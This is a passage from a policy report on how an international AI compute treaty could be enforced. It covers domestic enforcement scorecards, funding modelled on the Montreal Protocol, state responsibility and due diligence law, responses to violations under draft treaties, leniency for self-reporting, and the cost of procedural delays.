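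Aviation offers a partial alternative, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. Countries with large aviation markets can also reject American assurances. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

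The United States and China could therefore assess each other, and the international organisation could publish a common set of tests. Either country could refuse particular products without declaring the other's whole regulatory system a failure. This arrangement would not reveal a secret model that a government used only internally, and the proposal by Trager and colleagues does not address that problem because it covers only civilian AI.

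### A scorecard for enforcement capacity

The scorecard below is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It applies FATF's distinction between law and results to the components of domestic enforcement.

| Part | What the law should provide | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A named official can stop a training run because of its size | The agency halts a practice run within a day, in a drill without advance notice |
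| Register | Owners must report chip clusters above the treaty's limit | The agency locates 300 chips that reviewers pick at random from sales records |
| Inspectors | Inspectors can enter a site if its owner objects | The agency has filled its posts, and inspectors enter a site of the reviewers' choice within a day |
| Penalties | Courts or officials can take the gain from a violation and punish managers | The agency has imposed a serious penalty on a large domestic company in the past five years |
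| State programmes | The limit binds ministries, armed forces and their contractors | Inspectors with security clearance have counted chips at a defence site that the ministry did not choose |

A country would score 0 on each line if it had no adequate law, 1 if it had only the law, and 2 if it also passed the test. Its overall score should be its lowest score on any line, because a good register cannot make up for having no power to stop a run. On legal power, the United States, the EU, Britain and China all appear to score 0 today.

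The register test needs a large sample to detect a small share of missing chips. If the agency had lost track of 10% of the country's chips, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it had lost track of 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, and reviewers would need to sample 300 chips to raise it to 95%. Even then, the test would miss smuggled chips, which do not appear in the country's sales records.

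A new agency might fail the penalties test only because nobody has broken the law yet. Reviewers could then look at how the country has treated large companies in a comparable field, such as pollution or export controls.

State programmes would be the hardest item to score. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study partly because governments often do not publish the rules, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. A reviewer should record "unknown" rather than guess. But if a country could keep an "unknown" indefinitely, its rivals would have little reason to trust the rest of its score.

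Governments would also prepare for the tests, as some already do for FATF evaluations. Surprise drills and random samples make preparing harder, but they still measure only what a government can do on the day. It might choose not to enforce the rules in the same way against a favoured company.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

A state that scores poorly should get help as well as pressure. Since 1991, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid for developing countries to comply with the treaty. It finances factory conversions, technical advice and training. It also helps pay for small government offices that issue import licences, collect data and report to the treaty body.

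The Fund approves modest sums. In 2025 it approved $138.2 million for 286 projects in 101 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), or about $1.4 million per country. It approved another $111.3 million in July 2026. Refindustry reported that richer countries agreed to provide about $1 billion for the current three-year period. The parties were due to negotiate the 2027–2029 budget in November 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

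The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* credits the Fund with phasing out 510,094 tonnes of chemical production and consumption, weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. Developing countries have officially stopped using CFCs and several other groups of chemicals. They are also ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The same briefing criticises the Fund for leaving money unspent.

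The Fund was only partly responsible, because trade restrictions and cheaper substitutes also helped. Paying for a factory to close also doesn't ensure that nobody opens another. In 1999 the Fund agreed to give China $150 million to end CFC production, but the illegal CFC-11 appeared years later. In July 2026 the Fund decided to finance pilot projects for monitoring the atmosphere, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). These should help detect such violations.

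### An AI equivalent

An AI fund could pay for lawyers to draft statutes, software for chip registers, inspectors' salaries and a shared laboratory to test monitoring devices. As an illustration, an agency of 20 people might cost $3 million a year, including equipment. Supporting 40 such agencies would cost $120 million a year, less than the amount the Multilateral Fund approved in 2025.

Hardware would cost much more. Buying 1,000 clusters of 16 H100s at MIRI's price of $500,000 per cluster would cost $500 million. Connecting owners to monitored data centres would probably be cheaper than buying their chips.

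Money would not solve the shortage of specialists. If 40 new agencies each hired five people who could audit a large training run, they would need 200 in total, more than the staff of the EU's AI Office. A shared team could visit several countries in turn, much like the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose, while local officials kept the power to enter buildings and impose penalties.

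The Multilateral Fund usually pays for long projects in instalments and checks progress before releasing more money. An AI fund could do the same. It could pay for the statute first, then for the register, and release the rest after the agency passed a surprise drill. It should not cut off all help after a failed drill, because an agency that could not find the chips would need its inspectors even more.

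The comparison with ozone is weakest for companies that want to build forbidden models. A refrigerator maker can switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, but a developer that stops a large training run may have no equally profitable substitute. Trager and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI technology and its benefits with participating countries. That could give governments a reason to cooperate, but it would be a weaker incentive for a company that hoped to lead the market.

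## When a willing state cannot stop its own companies

Suppose a company secretly trains a model five times larger than an AI treaty allows, and its government, which meant to comply, finds out only afterwards. International law does not normally treat the company's act as the state's act. But the state may still have broken the treaty if it had a duty to prevent such training and did too little.

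### Whose act it is

Lawyers usually start from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat much of the text as customary law, although it is not a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attributable conduct includes that of state organs (Article 4), private bodies exercising governmental authority (Article 5) and private persons acting under the state's instructions, direction or control (Article 8).

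A company that trains a forbidden model under a defence ministry's direction would therefore be acting for the state, but one that only sells software to the ministry would not. Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct that it adopts as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. After Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated the occupation itself as Iran's act. A government that discovered an illegal model and kept it for its own use would similarly risk being held responsible for the model's development.

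The acts of courts and legislatures count as the state's conduct. If a judge suspends an agency's order to stop a training run, the state can therefore be in breach of a treaty even though its ministers did everything they could, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

### What due diligence requires

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

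*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a Uruguayan mill on a river shared with Argentina. The ICJ held that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not breached its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore breach its duty to notify even if it has taken enough care to prevent harm.

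The 2011 seabed advisory opinion arose because Nauru, a tiny Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but could not afford to cover the company's mistakes. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsor's "responsibility to ensure" compliance was a duty of due diligence. A state with adequate laws and supervision would not have to pay if the company still caused damage. The chamber required more care for riskier activities and held rich and poor sponsors to largely the same duties, so that companies would not seek out "sponsoring States of convenience".

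In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to private polluters. The state's wrongful act is its own failure to regulate them, so the companies' emissions need not be attributed to it. The Court called the standard of care "stringent" but said that what each state must do depends on its capabilities. The opinion was unanimous but is not binding, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

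The two advisory opinions imply different standards for a poor country with a large data centre. Allowing for weak capabilities makes sense with greenhouse gases, because a small country's failure usually adds little to the total. But a forbidden training run is just as dangerous in a small country as in a large one. An AI treaty should therefore follow the seabed opinion and hold every country that hosts large clusters to the same standard, with help for those that cannot meet it alone.

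### "Shall not permit" and "shall take measures to prevent"

If the treaty requires each party to "take measures to prevent" large runs, the government in the opening example may have complied. It would have to show that it had an adequate statute, a working register and enough inspectors.

A court would probably read "shall not permit" as a duty of due diligence too, although the phrase sounds stricter. It is unclear whether a government permits something it never discovered, and the ICJ has read even a duty to take "all measures necessary to ensure" that pollution does not harm other states as requiring due diligence. The wording would matter more after a government discovered a run. If it let the run continue because no official had the power to stop it, it would find it very hard to deny that it had permitted the run. Under the softer wording, it could at least point to its efforts.

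Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party does "not permit" training runs above the ceiling, "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities, and makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. It "takes measures to ensure" that Controlled research is monitored, but "prohibits and prevents" Banned research. A lawyer could argue that the stronger verbs guarantee a result, because the draft uses weaker ones elsewhere. In Miotti's draft, each party "undertakes to prohibit" systems above the ceiling. A state might claim that passing a law fulfils this duty, which would leave enforcement to a separate duty to take "appropriate measures".

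A treaty can require governments to guarantee that their companies comply. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage the object does on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. A similar rule for AI would end arguments about whether a government had tried hard enough, but one dishonest company would put an honest, careful government in breach. The promise of compensation would also be worth little after a catastrophe.

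### Telling weakness from connivance

When someone discovers a hall of undeclared chips, the host government will deny having known about it, whether or not officials tolerated it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidating chips may not reassure rivals if a country could deliberately undermine its own search.

**Worked example (illustrative figures).** Outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a government is conniving with its companies and an 80% chance that it is merely weak. Undeclared clusters come to light in 60% of conniving states and 15% of weak ones. After one discovery, the probability of connivance is

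(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

Suppose that when a cluster becomes known, the government is the first to report it in 60% of weak states but only 10% of conniving ones.

| What outsiders know | Probability of connivance |
|---|---|
| No news of any cluster | 20% before the search |
| An undeclared cluster has come to light | 50% |
| The government reported it first | 14% |
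| Outsiders found it first | 69% |

A prompt report would leave the government under less suspicion than before the discovery. This benefit would shrink if conniving governments learned to give up small clusters to protect large ones. If they reported 40% of discovered clusters, a report would reduce suspicion only from 50% to 40%.

A second discovery would raise suspicion from 50% to 80% if the two discoveries were independent, but they probably would not be. A government with no inspectors will miss one cluster after another, so repeated failures can also be a sign of weakness.

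Details of the violation may be more informative than the number of clusters. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct evidence would be. Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts found that its lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. Investigators of an AI violation could check whether a state-owned utility supplied the site's electricity, or whether police had ignored a tip-off.

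### The responses, from mildest to most severe

The first three responses below do not depend on knowing the government's motive. The later ones are more likely to punish the wrong party.

| Response | Who decides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Report and halt | The state's own government | Knowledge of the run and the power to stop it |
| Assistance | The state and its helpers | Consent |
| Foreign inspection | The host, by invitation, or the United States and China together under MIRI's draft | Credible information, for a challenge inspection |
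| Trade and chip cut-offs | Each supplier state | Often no prior breach, unless a trade treaty protects the sales |
| Action against the company | Any state with power over its assets, suppliers or staff | A legal link to the company |
| Countermeasures | Each injured state | A breach by the state itself |
| Protective Actions | Any party to MIRI's draft | Credible evidence, necessity and proportionality |

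Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, a party that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the technical body and halt it. The run can resume only with the body's approval. The article sets no deadline for either reporting or halting. A government also cannot report what its companies have not told it, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. If no official has the power to order a halt, the government may report a run but be unable to stop it.

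A government that could not stop an AI company could ask foreign engineers for help. Kazakhstan received similar help after it told the United States in 1993 about roughly 600 kg of weapons-grade uranium at a poorly guarded plant. An American team packed up the uranium and flew it to Tennessee the following year. MIRI's draft also mentions chips that the treaty's Executive Council could disable remotely, which would be especially useful to a weak state. But remote disabling would not work on older chips without the feature, and owners of undeclared clusters would have good reason to use those.

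The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree before foreign inspectors can carry out a challenge inspection, so each can veto an inspection of its own territory. If they agree, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials from another party may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete most of a training run at the ceiling, though the veto is a larger defect than the delay. The host and the requesting government must both approve the inspectors, and each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

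Refusing to sell chips to a country does not stop a training run on chips already there. Trade suspensions and grey lists work slowly, and they can reduce the tax revenue that a weak government needs to pay inspectors. Limiting new chips makes more sense as a precaution, since a country that cannot find its existing clusters should not acquire many more.

Other states can act against a company that its own government cannot stop. They can freeze its foreign assets, refuse visas to its managers, prosecute their own citizens who work for it and tell suppliers to stop serving it. These measures suit a willing but weak government because it can request them and share its evidence. However, other states could misuse them to damage a commercial rival. Some governments forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions, as the EU does for certain American measures against Cuba and Iran.

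A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement, by which an injured state tries to make another state comply. Under the 2001 Articles it must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the other state complies. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can act urgently to protect its rights.

Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has committed a breach. Other states may not use them against a government that took reasonable care if the treaty required nothing more. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) warn that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. That risk is considerable if there is a 50% chance that the government connived,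 although a weak government may also have been negligent.

An illegal training run may not have harmed anyone yet, but the ICJ confirmed that a state can be responsible for a breach without causing damage. Each party to an AI treaty could probably claim to be injured, because Article 42 allows this when one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. According to Withers' *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change* (2025), even a state that is not injured can demand an end to the breach and a promise not to repeat it, though not compensation for itself.

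### MIRI's Articles XI and XII

Article XI gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The article does not distinguish between a state that could not prevent a violation and one that knowingly allowed it, or between a state that reported the violation itself and one that others caught.

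Protective Actions under Article XII include cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party that acts must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

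A single party can decide to use force, but the Council's milder measures apparently require both the United States and China to agree. If a violation happened in one of those two countries, that country could block the milder measures and leave its rival with only unilateral ones. It could probably also block a finding that its own strike on another country was disproportionate.

Article XII applies to evidence against "a State or other actor", so an honest government's territory could become a target because of a company the government was trying to stop. An attacking state would not have to prove that the company was trying to build superintelligence, because of the draft's presumption about intent.

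Scher and colleagues argue that stating these consequences openly makes deterrence more effective, and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", a condition that is hard to apply to a training run. States' obligations under the Charter also override their obligations under other treaties. In 2014 the United States defended air strikes in Syria partly by arguing that the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to stop Islamic State's attacks. Many governments reject this doctrine, and even its supporters apply it to armed attacks.

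A safer option is for a willing government to invite another state to help it disable the site. Article XII should require other parties to offer this help, with a deadline of hours, before using force, unless the host is plainly protecting the company.

### Companies that leave, sue or wait

A company can leave a strict country by copying its model to a server abroad and moving a few dozen people. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. MIRI's draft treaty would make it hard to move to a non-member country, because such countries generally could not buy chips. A weak member state would be more attractive, since it could buy chips lawfully but might have few inspectors.

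The draft addresses one kind of operation split between countries by holding each country responsible for its part. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to run chips in a third, all three countries must prevent the banned work. The first country could also prosecute citizens who continue the work abroad, if another country is willing to hand them over.

Companies can also use investment treaties to sue states before international tribunals. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought such a claim. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall, to settle that claim and lawsuits in German courts. Tribunals usually award money rather than overturn the policy, so a claim need not stop a shutdown, but the possible cost could deter a poor government from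 ordering one.

In 2011 Philip Morris reorganised its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and used that company to challenge Australia's cigarette-packaging law. Australia won, but the case took four years. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, lets governments block such claims against tobacco controls. An AI treaty should require its parties to block such claims against training limits.

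Other companies can wait for a friendlier government. In 2000 the US Justice Department persuaded a judge to order Microsoft's break-up. An appeals court overturned the order in June 2001, and by September the department, under a new president, had stopped seeking a break-up. A state remains bound by its treaties after a change of government, but the new government may lack the political will to carry them out.

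### Leniency and feigned weakness

A government that discovers a violation before anyone else has to decide whether to disclose it. If it cares only about penalties, it will report when

penalty after reporting < chance that others find out × penalty if they do

If a company faces a 40% chance of discovery and a $100 million penalty, reporting a violation makes financial sense only if it costs less than $40 million. A treaty that treated reported and concealed violations alike would therefore encourage companies to conceal them.

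In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and claimed the government had not known. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. An exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the board reported Iran to the Council in 2006. Self-reporting probably helped South Korea, but its experiments were also far smaller than Iran's and it was an American ally. The report was also not entirely spontaneous, since inspectors had already been asking about related work.

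If weakness always excused a violation, a complicit government would have good reason to keep its inspectors few and badly paid. The treaty could discourage this by granting leniency only to governments that admit foreign inspectors, open their electricity and customs records, and hand over the illegal chips. A complicit government that met these conditions would risk losing the project it was trying to hide, whereas an honest one would lose some privacy and pride.

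Suppose 80% of weak governments and 20% of conniving ones would accept those conditions. In the earlier example, acceptance would lower the probability that the government is conniving from 50% to 20%, and refusal would raise it to 80%. Refusal should not by itself justify force, because some honest governments would refuse to protect military secrets.

Leniency should also apply only to the penalty. A state that had repeatedly lost track of chips could receive money and still have to move its remaining chips into a few monitored buildings. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body require such a move.

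### Delays an AI treaty could not afford

The chemical weapons treaty allows up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days for AI and suggest that even five may be too long. The table compares several delays with the time needed for a training run at MIRI's ceiling.

| Step | Time | Runs 1,000 H100s could finish | Runs 10,000 H100s could finish |
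|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation under MIRI's Article XI | 5 days | 0.4 | 4 |
| Clarification under the chemical weapons treaty | 10 days | 0.9 | 9 |
| China's suppression of illegal CFC-11 after public evidence | About 1 year | 32 | 315 |
| Iran, from exposure to the Security Council | About 3.5 years | 110 | 1,100 |
| *Pulp Mills*, from filing to judgment | About 4 years | 125 | 1,250 |

Miotti's draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, with no deadline. That would be acceptable for deciding who was at fault and who should pay, but not for stopping the run.

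International courts can act quickly when they have to. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to delay Arizona's execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The court issued the order the next day. The US government forwarded it to Arizona's governor without comment, and Arizona executed LaGrand that same day. The court later held that its order had been binding.

An AI treaty would need to give someone authority to carry out such an order. It could give a government 24 hours to stop a suspected run or admit people who can, and leave until later whether the government had connived in it. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too slow for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could reach the ceiling in under three hours. Sites of that size would need inspectors or meters in place before the run began.
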